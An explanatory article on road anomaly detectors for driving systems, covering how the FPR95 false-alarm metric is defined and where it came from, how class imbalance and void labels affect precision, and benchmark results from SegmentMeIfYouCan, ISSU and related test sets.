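# False positive rates of road anomaly detectors at high recall

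## What a road anomaly detector does and how its false alarms are counted

A road anomaly detector is computer-vision software that marks the parts of a camera image showing something absent from a driving system's training data, such as a lost tyre, a sofa or a deer. Researchers build these detectors around semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car, person or sky. Most detectors start from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from European cities, and the 19 classes used to score segmentation networks on it. A detector can miss an anomaly or mark ordinary scenery by mistake, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. A setting that catches nearly every anomalous pixel will also mark some asphalt, kerb and shadow, and a driving system that acted on those marks might brake unnecessarily. Researchers usually measure these false alarms by the false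 positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95).

### From class probabilities to a map of anomalies

The need for a separate detector comes from the form of a segmentation network's output. For every pixel the network computes one raw number f(c) per class c, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into positive values that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(f(c)) / Σ exp(f(k)), with the sum running over all classes k

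Engineers read p(c) as the probability of class c. All of the probability goes to the 19 classes and none remains for "something else", so the network has to label a pixel on a tiger as one of the 19. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) show a segmentation network, state of the art at the time, labelling a tiger "person" with high confidence. In their review of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) treat such confident errors as a basic limitation of networks with a fixed list of classes.

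Papers differ in what they call an anomaly. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), the benchmark that most of the figures below come from, defines an anomaly as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data. By this definition, a car in a novel colour is not an anomaly. Shoeb and colleagues call objects outside the training classes "out-of-distribution" and use "anomaly" for rare members of a known class.

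One remedy is to add a twentieth class for everything else, but this class would need training examples, and Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there may be infinitely many of those. Chan and colleagues included a detector of this type in their first comparison, using the regions that Cityscapes leaves unclassified as training examples for the extra class. Like the other detectors they tested, it gives every pixel an anomaly score, which is higher where an anomaly is more likely.

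The simplest score needs no extra training at all. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the highest class probability as a baseline for whole images in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), and road benchmarks apply it pixel by pixel:

s = 1 − max p(c), with the maximum taken over the classes

If the network gives a pixel of asphalt a probability of 0.97 for "road", the pixel's score is 0.03, which is one minus the highest class probability. A pixel on a stuffed toy might get 0.40 for "person", 0.35 for "vegetation" and less for each of the other classes, so its score is 0.60. The software marks every pixel whose score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks the toy but not the asphalt. A pixel on the kerb with 0.55 for "road" and 0.44 for "sidewalk" has a score of 0.45, so lowering the threshold to 0.4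 to catch a toy with a lower score also marks the kerb. If a pixel on the tiger gets 0.98 for "person", its score is 0.02, which is lower than the asphalt's, so any threshold low enough to mark the tiger also marks the road under it.

Different detectors score pixels on different scales. A score of one minus the highest of 19 class probabilities cannot exceed 18/19, while a score that measures how far a pixel's internal features are from those of the known classes has no upper limit. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore not comparable between detectors, so benchmarks compare them at equal recall.

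### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Once a threshold δ is in place and the test images have labels, every counted pixel falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are anomalous pixels above the threshold and false negatives (FN) are anomalous pixels below it. False positives (FP) are ordinary pixels above the threshold, and true negatives (TN) are the ordinary pixels that stay below. Three ratios follow:

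recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of anomalous pixels that the detector marks. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that it marks. Precision is the share of marked pixels that are anomalous. Precision is therefore the figure to use when judging whether an alarm is worth braking for, and most of the confusion over these figures comes from using the false positive rate instead.

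Lowering the threshold lets more pixels through, so recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay level. Precision can move either way, though it usually sinks as recall nears 100%. Average precision condenses the whole curve into one number, the area under precision plotted against recall:

average precision = ∫ precision(δ) d recall(δ)

FPR95 reads off a single point instead. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) gives the plainest recipe: lower the threshold until it takes in 95% of the obstacle pixels, then count the false positives that have come in along the way. Shoeb and colleagues write it as a minimum over thresholds:

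FPR95 = min FPR(δ) over all δ with recall(δ) ≥ 0.95

Chan and colleagues require recall to equal 0.95, which gives the same result unless many pixels have the same score. A detector that assigned scores at random would mark 95% of all pixels as anomalous to reach 95% recall, so its FPR95 would be 95%.

These calculations pool the pixels of the entire test set before computing any ratio, at least in the procedure that Shoeb and colleagues follow. Large objects therefore dominate the result. In one of the test sets described below, anomalies cover between 0.5% and 40% of an image, so the largest counts as much as eighty of the smallest, and a detector can reach 95% recall while missing a small animal entirely.

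For that reason Chan and colleagues also count components, which are connected patches of anomalous pixels in the labels or predictions. A predicted component is a false positive (FP) when the share of its pixels on a labelled anomaly is at most a threshold τ. A labelled component is found (TP) when its overlap with the predictions exceeds τ, and missed (FN) otherwise. The overlap is the area the labelled component shares with the predicted components touching it, divided by the area they cover together, excluding any part on another labelled anomaly. The component score F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP) combines these counts, and the benchmark averages it over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

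### Where the 95% comes from

The practice of measuring the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) predates road anomaly detection. It comes from patch matching, the problem of deciding whether two small cut-outs from photographs show the same physical point. *Learning Spread-out Local Feature Descriptors* (2017) describes FPR95 as the standard metric in earlier patch-matching work, on test sets of 100,000 pairs, half of them matching.

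When Liang and colleagues applied FPR95 to unfamiliar images in 2017, they made known images the positive class. Their threshold accepts 95% of known images, so 5% raise a false alarm by construction, and their "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as known. The fall they report, from 34.7% to 4.3%, is therefore in missed anomalies. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) made anomalies the positive class and cited patch-matching papers for the metric. FPR95 thus took on the meaning it has on road benchmarks, which is the share of ordinary examples that raise a false alarm while the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Both conventions are still in use. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts known images as positives, so comparing its figures with those of a road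 benchmark would mean comparing misses with false alarms.

The 95% recall setting is not specific to roads. Hendrycks and colleagues measured their image detectors at 95% recall and their text detectors at 90%. They wanted one strict setting at which strong detectors would still differ, and they noted the practical value of catching nearly all anomalies with few false alarms.

Blum and colleagues brought the measure to driving scenes. They rank detectors by average precision, because ordinary pixels far outnumber anomalous ones, and add FPR95 because false positives at high recall matter in safety-critical use. Chan and colleagues do the same, using FPR95 to consider "the safety point of view". They explain that it indicates how many false positives a detector must produce to reach a desired recall. For a car, it makes sense to set the required recall first and then count the resulting false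 alarms, because a missed obstacle is the error that can lead straight to a collision.

A low FPR95 can still mean many false alarms for each correct detection when negatives far outnumber positives. In patch matching, *Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021) accepts FPR95 for the balanced task of verifying pairs, but places it far from the best operating point for matching whole images, where non-matching candidates are very numerous and false positives are harmful. For unbalanced data, *HPatches* (2017) ranks FPR95 above the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, and ranks precision and recall above both. Road images have a similar imbalance, since a small obstacle sits on a wide stretch of asphalt.

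### The two test sets and the pixels they leave out

How severe the imbalance is depends on the images. Chan and colleagues built two test sets, with labels that annotators drew pixel by pixel.

RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, with 262 anomalous components that can lie anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany, with 388 components, all on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Detecting obstacles is in principle a different task from detecting anomalies. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fallen tree, which is an obstacle because of where it lies, although "vegetation" is a familiar class. The difference hardly matters in RoadObstacle21, because Chan and colleagues chose objects that would also count as anomalies.

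Both sets label some pixels void instead of anomalous or ordinary. Void pixels are excluded from the evaluation, so a detector that marks them does not incur a false positive. In RoadAnomaly21, the annotators used void for ambiguous cases and for things outside the Cityscapes classes that are not the anomalies of interest, such as mountains, water in the background and street lights. In RoadObstacle21, everything outside the road is void. Void pixels make up about 4% of RoadAnomaly21 and about 61% of RoadObstacle21, based on the published shares of anomalous and ordinary pixels (13.83% and 82.17% in RoadAnomaly21, 0.12% and 39.08% in RoadObstacle21).

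RoadObstacle21 counts false alarms only within a road boundary drawn by annotators, so a detector could mark every building, parked car and tree beside the road without changing its FPR95. This is defensible because a car doesn't need to brake for a building off the road. But a vehicle would have to estimate the boundary itself, and errors in that estimate would expose it to some of the false alarms that the benchmark leaves out.

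### The same rate, a different precision

Take a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, and write a and b for the shares of anomalous and ordinary pixels. Then

precision = 0.95a / (0.95a + 0.01b)

At 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, true positives make up 0.95 × 13.83% = 13.14% of all pixels in RoadAnomaly21, and false positives make up 0.01 × 82.17% = 0.82%. Precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, is 13.14 / 13.96, or about 94%. In RoadObstacle21, true positives make up 0.95 × 0.12% = 0.114% of all pixels and false positives 0.01 × 39.08% = 0.391%, so precision is about 23%.

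The same calculation works for two related test sets whose pixel shares Chan and colleagues also list. LostAndFound is an older German collection of road hazards with labels for only the obstacles and the road surface. The Fishyscapes version adds labels for the rest of the scene.

| Test set | Anomalous pixels | Ordinary pixels counted | Ordinary per anomalous pixel | Precision at 95% recall and 1% false positive rate |
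|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 6 | 94% |
| LostAndFound, test | 0.12% | 15.31% | 128 | 43% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 326 | 23% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 0.23% | 81.13% | 353 | 21% |

LostAndFound and RoadObstacle21 have the same share of obstacle pixels, but precision in the table differs almost twofold because RoadObstacle21 counts 2.5 times as much ordinary road. The choice of which pixels to label void therefore changes precision even when the detector's error rates stay the same. A false positive rate of 1% is too high when the object on the road is small. To reach 94% precision on RoadObstacle21, a detector with 95% recall would need a false positive rate of roughly 0.018%, about 1/55 of the 1% that suffices on RoadAnomaly21.

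Average precision depends in the same way on how rare anomalous pixels are. A detector with random scores would have an average precision of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, because those are the shares of counted pixels that are anomalous. Its FPR95 would be 95% on both datasets.

*Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (2017), a paper on patch matching, reports that the evaluation code of some earlier papers computed the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision, but reported it as the false positive rate. The error is hard to notice on a balanced test, where a false positive rate of 1% at 95% recall corresponds to a false discovery rate of 1.04%. On RoadObstacle21, the same false positive rate and recall would give a false discovery rate of about 77% because the classes are so imbalanced.

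Most of the time, the road in front of a car has no anomalies on it. Every pixel the detector marks is then a false positive, so precision is zero whether it marks one pixel or thousands, and recall is undefined because there are no anomaly pixels to find. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 contains at least one anomaly, so precision on that set describes only scenes where there is something to detect. The false positive rate is still meaningful on an empty road, but whether the rate measured on a test set holds there depends on the scenery and the threshold.

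### A threshold that needs the labels

Finding the score that 95% of the anomalous pixels exceed requires knowing which pixels are anomalous. *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) describes assuming that a given percentage of anomalies must be detected during testing, calculating the threshold from that percentage, and measuring the false positive rate at that threshold. On SegmentMeIfYouCan, the organisers keep the test labels on their server. Developers submit predictions and the evaluation software finds the 95% point, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance.

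FPR95 is measured at a threshold chosen using the test set's own labels, so that the detector catches 95% of the anomalous pixels. A vehicle has no labels for the road ahead, so its maker must set the threshold beforehand on other images. A change of camera, weather or country can shift the scores, and the same threshold might then catch only 80% of the anomalous pixels, or catch 99% of them at several times the expected false positive rate.

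The component counts also depend on a threshold chosen using the labels, but a different one. Chan and colleagues generate their default maps at the threshold with the highest pixel-wise F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They also discard predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in RoadAnomaly21 and 50 pixels in RoadObstacle21. A count of false components from their results is therefore not a count at 95% recall. They warn that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment".

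A developer without labelled anomalies could set the threshold on ordinary images alone, for instance at the score that 1% of ordinary pixels exceed. This fixes the false positive rate, at least for similar images, but leaves the recall unknown. The alternative is to set aside some labelled anomalies for choosing the threshold. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) does this for points from a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance. For the task of giving every point either a known class or the label "outlier", it calibrates a threshold on 17 validation sequences and keeps it fixed on 16 test sequences. This is closer to what a vehicle maker would face, although the validation and test anomalies came from the same sensor vehicle. *DriveOSS* still reports FPR95 for comparing anomaly scores.

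## False positive rates reported on benchmark test sets

The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has an anomaly track, which uses the RoadAnomaly21 images, and an obstacle track, which uses RoadObstacle21. In 2021 the best detector had an FPR95 of 15.0% on the anomaly track and 0.8% on the obstacle track. The lowest test-set figures published since then are 2.0% and 0.04%, though no single detector has reached both. Papers mix several kinds of result in their comparisons, so interpreting a figure requires knowing where it came from.

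### From 2021 to 2026

Chan and colleagues ran the first comparison. The highest-class-probability baseline, listed as maximum softmax, had an FPR95 of 72.0% on the anomaly track and 16.6% on the obstacle track. SynBoost, which compares the photograph with an artificial reconstruction, had rates of 61.9% and 3.1%. Maximized entropy, which adds outlier data to training, had rates of 15.0% and 0.8%. Given the share of obstacle pixels in RoadObstacle21, a drop from 16.6% to 0.8% raises precision at 95% recall from under 2% to about 27%.

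*RbA* (Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) reported false positive rates of 11.6% and 0.5% on the two tracks, using a network that proposes whole regions instead of classifying pixels one by one. DenseHybrid, from the same year, had lower rates (9.8% and 0.2%) but also lower average precision. Nayal and colleagues object that DenseHybrid's developers fine-tuned a different model for each benchmark, while RbA used the same model throughout.

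*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) combined RbA's scores with boxes from an object detector and set separate thresholds inside and outside the boxes. FPR95 fell to 7.7% and 0.05%. Average precision on the anomaly track also fell, from 90.9% to 85.6%, so the improvement at 95% recall came with lower precision at other recall levels. Ablation tests, which remove one part of the system at a time, gave lower anomaly-track rates, down to 3.82%. But RPL, one of the detectors OoDDINO builds on, also had a lower rate in those tests (7.18%) than in the main comparison (11.7%), and the paper does not state which images the ablations used.

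*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest test-set comparison. Its detector has the lowest false positive rate on the obstacle track, 0.04%. On the anomaly track its rate is 4.1%, and UNO, a detector from 2024, has the lowest rate, 2.0%. The paper lists RbA at 4.6% on the anomaly track and 0.1% on the obstacle track, far below the figures in the original RbA paper, and does not explain the difference. A later submission under the same name would explain it. If the newer figures are right, RbA alone has a lower anomaly-track rate than RbA with OoDDINO added, and the improvement that Liu and colleagues found holds only against the older version of RbA.

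*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports an FPR95 of 3.5% on the anomaly track and 0.6% on the obstacle track for its detector, VL-Anomaly, but these figures probably come from validation images and so do not belong with the test results in this section. Calculating FPR95 requires labels, which He, Tang and colleagues state they had only for the validation images, 10 for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track. Their table nevertheless lists the figures beside test scores from earlier papers. They also ran ODIN, a 2017 refinement of class confidence, and got 3.6% on the anomaly track, where Chan and colleagues measured 71.7% on the test set. They used ODIN with a newer network, which may explain part of that difference. On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 labelled images, VL-Anomaly scores 12.9%, close to the 13.2% of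 Mask2Anomaly, the detector it extends. A real fall from Mask2Anomaly's 14.6% to 3.5% on the anomaly track would therefore be surprising.

In the table below, "organisers" marks the runs by Chan and colleagues on the test set, and "benchmark" marks figures that later papers present as benchmark results. The organisers' results are dated by the year of the run, and the rest by the year of the method's paper.

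| Method | Year | Outlier data in training | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Kind of result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2021 | No | 72.0% | 16.6% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| ODIN | 2021 | No | 71.7% | 15.4% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| Embedding density | 2021 | No | 70.8% | 46.4% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| Void classifier | 2021 | Yes | 63.5% | 41.5% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
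| Image resynthesis | 2021 | No | 25.9% | 4.7% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| Road inpainting | 2021 | No | – | 47.1% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| SynBoost | 2021 | Yes | 61.9% | 3.1% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| Maximized entropy | 2021 | Yes | 15.0% | 0.8% | Organisers | Chan and colleagues |
| PEBAL | 2022 | Yes | 40.8% | 12.7% | Benchmark | Nayal and colleagues |
| DenseHybrid | 2022 | Yes | 9.8% | 0.2% | Benchmark | Nayal and colleagues |
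| RbA | 2022 | No | 15.9% | 3.3% | Benchmark | Nayal and colleagues |
| RbA | 2022 | Yes | 11.6% | 0.5% | Benchmark | Nayal and colleagues |
| Mask2Anomaly | 2023 | Yes | 14.6% | 0.2% | Benchmark | Liu and colleagues |
| RbA with OoDDINO | 2025 | Yes | 7.7% | 0.05% | Benchmark | Liu and colleagues |
| RbA, newer figures | 2022 | Variant not stated | 4.6% | 0.1% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
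| UNO | 2024 | Yes | 2.0% | 0.2% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
| PixOOD | 2024 | No | 54.3% | 0.3% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
| UEM | 2025 | Yes | 4.7% | 0.1% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
| FlowCLAS | 2026 | Yes | 6.6% | 0.1% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
| SAFe | 2026 | No | 4.1% | 0.04% | Benchmark | Delić and colleagues |
| VL-Anomaly | 2026 | Yes | 3.5% | 0.6% | Own run, probably validation images | He and colleagues |

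Most false positive rates reported on the obstacle track are now close to the smallest value their rounding can show. A reported 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, which on RoadObstacle21 corresponds to a precision of 85% to 66% at 95% recall.

### How the detectors score a pixel

Detectors based on class confidence compute their score from the segmentation network's ordinary output. ODIN divides the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax step and slightly perturbs the image, which changed the false positive rates of the maximum softmax baseline by about one percentage point or less. Embedding density instead measures how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes. It did about as well as maximum softmax on the anomaly track, but on the obstacle track it marked 46.4% of ordinary road as obstacles, compared with 16.6% for maximum softmax. Chan and colleagues attribute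 this weakness to domain shift, since RoadObstacle21 shows many kinds of road surface.

Training with outlier data changes the output itself. Maximized entropy scores a pixel by the spread of its class probabilities,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and log 19, about 2.94, when 19 classes share it equally. The developers trained the network to spread its probabilities on images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while it continued to learn the known classes from Cityscapes. Unfamiliar objects then score higher, so the threshold for 95% recall can be set further above the scores of ordinary asphalt. RbA gives a clearer test of this effect because Nayal and colleagues report results with and without outlier data. They pasted objects from 300 COCO images into Cityscapes scenes and retrained 0.21% of the network's parameters. FPR95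 fell from 15.9% to 11.6% on the anomaly track and from 3.3% to 0.5% on the obstacle track. Training with outlier data does not guarantee a low false positive rate, however, as the results for PEBAL and the void classifier show.

A resynthesis detector generates a new image from the network's own class map and compares it with the photograph. If the network has labelled a sofa "road", the new image shows asphalt where the sofa stands, and the mismatch becomes the anomaly score. Familiar scenery that the network labels correctly should look much the same in both images, even where the class probabilities are uncertain. Image resynthesis reached FPR95 values of 25.9% and 4.7% in 2021 without outlier data. Road inpainting, which erases patches of road and fills them in from their surroundings, had better average precision than image resynthesis on the obstacle track (52.6% against 37.2%) but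 ten times the FPR95. It evidently gave some obstacles scores close to those of plain road, which greatly raises the false positive rate at 95% recall.

Mask-based detectors build on networks such as Mask2Former, which proposes a set of regions for each image. Region n has a mask M_n, giving each pixel's degree of membership, and a probability P_n(k) for each known class k. The support for class k at pixel x, and the RbA score, are

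L_k(x) = Σ P_n(k) M_n(x), with the sum running over all regions

RbA(x) = −Σ tanh(L_k(x)), with the sum running over the known classes

Under RbA, which sums over all classes, a pixel in the middle of the road with support of 0.98 for "road" and none for any other class scores −0.75. A pixel on a sofa not covered by any region, with support of 0.01 for each of the 19 classes, scores −0.19, and the higher score marks it as more anomalous. A pixel at the kerb with support of 0.50 for "road" and 0.45 for "sidewalk" scores −0.88 and counts as known, whereas a score based only on the highest class would make it suspicious. With the same network design and no outlier data, switching from a highest-class score to RbA's sum lowered FPR95 from 16.9% to 11.8% on RoadAnomaly and from 22.1% to 10.6% on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound.

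The newest family takes its features from large pretrained vision models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from enormous collections of unlabelled images. PixOOD compares each patch of the image with 1,000 stored prototypes per known class. SAFe instead estimates how probable a patch's feature vector z is under each known class y and adds up the results, weighted by how common the classes are:

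p(z) = Σ p(z | y) P(y)

A low p(z) gives a high anomaly score. SAFe needs no outlier data, though it also filters its scores segment by segment. Delić and colleagues used validation images from three datasets to test how much the pretraining contributes. When they replaced a network trained on labelled photographs with the DINOv3 version of the same type of network, the average FPR95 fell from 17.7% to 7.8%. They attribute the drop to more general features from large-scale pretraining, which would give fewer ordinary but unusual-looking patches a low probability.

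VL-Anomaly, by He and colleagues, uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It lowers the anomaly score of pixels whose features fit the name of a known class, so an odd-looking cloud can still be recognized as sky. The evidence for fewer false alarms at high recall is mixed. In their ablation on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, the full design raised average precision from 46.0% to 69.5%, but also raised FPR95 from 4.4% to 8.4%.

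### Best values by dataset

In *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, Laskar and colleagues (2025) compiled the lowest FPR95 that any method had reached on each of the common test sets, for comparison with their own dataset, ISSU. They assembled ISSU from Indian driving images, and its test set has 980 still images and 1,138 labelled frames from 103 short videos. They evaluated the still images and the video frames separately, each once over the whole scene and once over only the road and the anomalies.

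| Test set | Where false alarms count | Best in Laskar and colleagues | Lower figure in Delić and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | Road | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| LostAndFound | Road | 0.6% | – |
| ISSU, still images | Road | 1.2% | – |
| ISSU, video frames | Road | 10.1% | 4.4% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Whole scene | 0.3% | – |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Whole scene | 1.3% | – |
| ISSU, still images | Whole scene | 3.0% | – |
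| RoadAnomaly21 | Whole scene | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| StreetHazards | Whole scene | 13.0% | – |
| ISSU, video frames | Whole scene | 24.7% | 19.0% |

The 0.3% false positive rate on Fishyscapes Static is a poor guide to performance on real objects, because the objects in that set were artificially inserted. The best methods on the ISSU stills had the advantage of learning the known classes from ISSU's own training images, which come from the same sources as the stills. On ISSU's video frames, which come from different cameras, the best rate is about eight times as high.

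A detector's low false positive rate on stills also doesn't carry over to video. UNO has the best whole-scene rate on the stills, 3.0%, but wrongly marks 89.7% of ordinary pixels as anomalous on the video frames, because catching a few hard objects there takes an extremely low threshold. SAFe has a mediocre rate of 17.7% on the stills, but this rises only to 19.0% on the video frames, so choosing between the two based on the stills alone would mean picking the far worse detector for video.

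### Why obstacle-track rates are lower

Because FPR95 is a proportion, restricting the obstacle track to road pixels does not automatically lower it. It falls when the remaining pixels are easier to classify, and road pixels usually are. Laskar and colleagues note that road surfaces look similar even in datasets from different countries, while the rest of a street scene includes shopfronts, fences, foliage and distant clutter.

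de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, measured the effect directly. They ran a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound and got an FPR95 of 1.81% when they counted only the road region. When they counted the full frame, the same model had an FPR95 of 70.49%, and average precision fell from 87.46% to 0.20%. The obstacles are the same in both cases, so the threshold for 95% recall should be too. Since counted road covers 15.31% of the pixels in this test set, the model must have marked roughly 83% of everything outside it.

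That figure may be somewhat too high. Chan and colleagues report that LostAndFound has no off-road labels, so some off-road "false alarms" may be objects that really do fit no known class. But such objects could hardly fill most of a street scene. The result also fits PixOOD's false positive rates on SegmentMeIfYouCan, which are 0.3% on the obstacle track and 54.3% on the anomaly track.

The two tracks also use different images, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of the road restriction alone. The Swiss and German roads of RoadObstacle21 are closer to the European streets of Cityscapes than many of RoadAnomaly21's web images are. ISSU allows a comparison on the same images. Delić and colleagues report that counting only the road lowers the false positive rate on the stills from 39.4% to 4.3% for PixOOD and from 17.7% to 1.5% for SAFe. UNO does not improve on the video frames,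 where its rate is 92.3% with only the road counted. The restriction helps a detector whose false positives are mostly off the road, but not one whose threshold is so low that it also marks the road surface as anomalous.

### What a place in the ranking is worth

Each track uses the same images and hidden labels for all entrants, so a lower FPR95 means one complete system did better than another on those images. The scoring formula may not be the reason, because Chan and colleagues let participants choose their own network and training data. The choice of network can matter more than the formula. Without outlier data, RbA's formula gave an FPR95 of 82.7% on RoadAnomaly with ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, and 11.8% with Swin-B, a newer transformer.

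The anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, is also small. If its pictures are equal in size, an anomaly that fills 40% of one picture holds nearly 3% of all the anomalous pixels in the set. Two such anomalies together hold more than the 5% that a detector may miss, so a few pictures can account for a difference of one or two percentage points between leading entries.

Neither track measures the rate of false alarms in ordinary driving, where most frames show an empty road. A detector with an FPR95 of 0.04% on RoadObstacle21 could have a higher or lower false positive rate there.

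The ranking also does not account for computing time. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues aim for 25 images per second, and their version of PixOOD reached 75 on an embedded computer with images reduced to 640 pixels on the longer side. They measured the 1.81% on LostAndFound at full resolution, so it does not apply to the reduced images.

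## Why the last few per cent of anomalous pixels cost so many false alarms

FPR95 is measured at a single threshold, which must be low enough to include the last few anomalous pixels needed for 95% recall. How far most anomalous pixels stand out from the road makes no difference. If a detector scores some objects as low as road or sky, the threshold has to fall to that level, and most of the image then counts as anomalous. This is how UNO can have an FPR95 of 3.0% on one part of ISSU and 89.7% on another.

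### A detector that finds 90% of the pixels

In an invented test set with 1,000 anomalous pixels and 100,000 ordinary ones, a detector scores 900 of the anomalous pixels above every ordinary pixel. The other 100 belong to a grey crate that the network confuses with asphalt, and their scores follow the same distribution as those of the ordinary pixels. At 90% recall the detector has no false positives. To reach 95% it must detect 50 of the crate's pixels, and a threshold low enough to do that also flags half the ordinary pixels. The detector gains 50 true positives and 50,000 false positives, so its FPR95 is 50%. Its average precision is still about 90%, because precision is 100% up to 90% recall.

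If a share h of the anomalous pixels score like background and the rest score above it, the false positive rate at recall r is

FPR(r) = (r − (1 − h)) / h, for r above 1 − h

and zero at lower recall. The table gives the result for three values of h.

| Anomalous pixels that score like background | 90% recall | 95% recall | 98% recall | 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
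| 10% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% |

If a detector scores 4% of anomalous pixels below almost all normal ones, it can look faultless at 95% recall but useless at 98%. FPR95 alone cannot distinguish it from a detector that finds every anomalous pixel.

In this model, FPR95 never exceeds 95%, the value that random scores give. A detector with a higher FPR95 gives the hardest anomalous pixels lower anomaly scores than nearly all ordinary pixels.

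Several published detectors have high average precision but also a very high FPR95. On PANIC, another set of road images with anomalies, Delić and colleagues list a detector called ContMAV with an average precision of 91.7% and an FPR95 of 66.4%. Shoeb and colleagues list a more extreme case on a cleaned version of LostAndFound, where a method they call LR has the second-highest average precision (83.7%) and the highest component score, but an FPR95 of 100%. On RoadObstacle21, the same method has an FPR95 of 0.2%. RbA's FPR95 is also higher on LostAndFound (22.6%) than on RoadObstacle21 (0.08%).

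LR probably marks a few regions with confidence and gives everything else the same lowest score, so a threshold low enough to catch an obstacle it missed also flags the whole road. The component results suggest this, since on average 95.9% of each region that LR marks lies on a real obstacle, but its average overlap with the labelled obstacles is only 49.7%. Domain shift is an unlikely reason because LostAndFound is closer than RoadObstacle21 to Cityscapes in camera, lighting and country.

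### How the ISSU study tests for missed objects

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, the ISSU study by Laskar and colleagues, goes furthest in tracing high false positive rates to particular objects. Its images come from three existing collections of Indian driving scenes, including one that covers fog, rain and low light and another made up of dashcam videos. Annotators searched the still images for objects that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, stood on the road or within two metres of it, and could damage a vehicle or change its path. The 980 stills with such an object became the test images, and the rest were split into 3,436 for training and 762 for validation.

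Tyres, bins, animals, traffic cones, heaps of sand and deep potholes count as anomalies. Auto-rickshaws do not, because they are so common on Indian roads. A detector trained in Europe could reasonably mark them, since Cityscapes has no class for them, but the annotators labelled them void, which excludes them from the evaluation. The evaluation also ignores anomalies smaller than 7 × 7 pixels.

The study has three kinds of test. In the in-domain test, detectors learn the known classes from ISSU's training images and run on the stills. In the cross-domain test, they learn the classes from Cityscapes instead. The cross-sensor test uses the video frames, which come from a consumer dashcam with lower image quality. Laskar and colleagues cut the videos into clips averaging 8.5 seconds and labelled about ten frames from each.

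The comparison covers eight detectors, three pixel-based and five mask-based. The pixel-based ones are PixOOD and two older detectors, JSR-Net and DaCUP, which look for pixels that a reconstruction of the image reproduces badly. The mask-based ones are RbA, EAM, UNO, Mask2Anomaly and a version of PEBAL that Laskar and colleagues adapted to masks. Three of these ran both with and without outlier data. The table gives the cross-domain results on the stills.

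| Detector | Kind | Outlier data | FPR95, whole scene | Recall at 5% false positive rate, whole scene | FPR95, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSR-Net | Pixel | No | 55.7% | 5.1% | 11.9% |
| DaCUP | Pixel | No | 50.7% | 16.4% | 9.2% |
| PixOOD | Pixel | No | 73.7% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| RbA | Mask | No | 97.3% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| EAM | Mask | No | 96.3% | 68.8% | 93.8% |
| PEBAL | Mask | No | 96.6% | 71.1% | 98.1% |
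| RbA | Mask | Yes | 80.8% | 79.0% | 68.9% |
| EAM | Mask | Yes | 95.4% | 71.7% | 93.4% |
| PEBAL | Mask | Yes | 64.9% | 79.7% | 40.8% |
| UNO | Mask | Yes | 93.0% | 79.2% | 90.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly | Mask | Yes | 79.8% | 69.0% | 45.8% |

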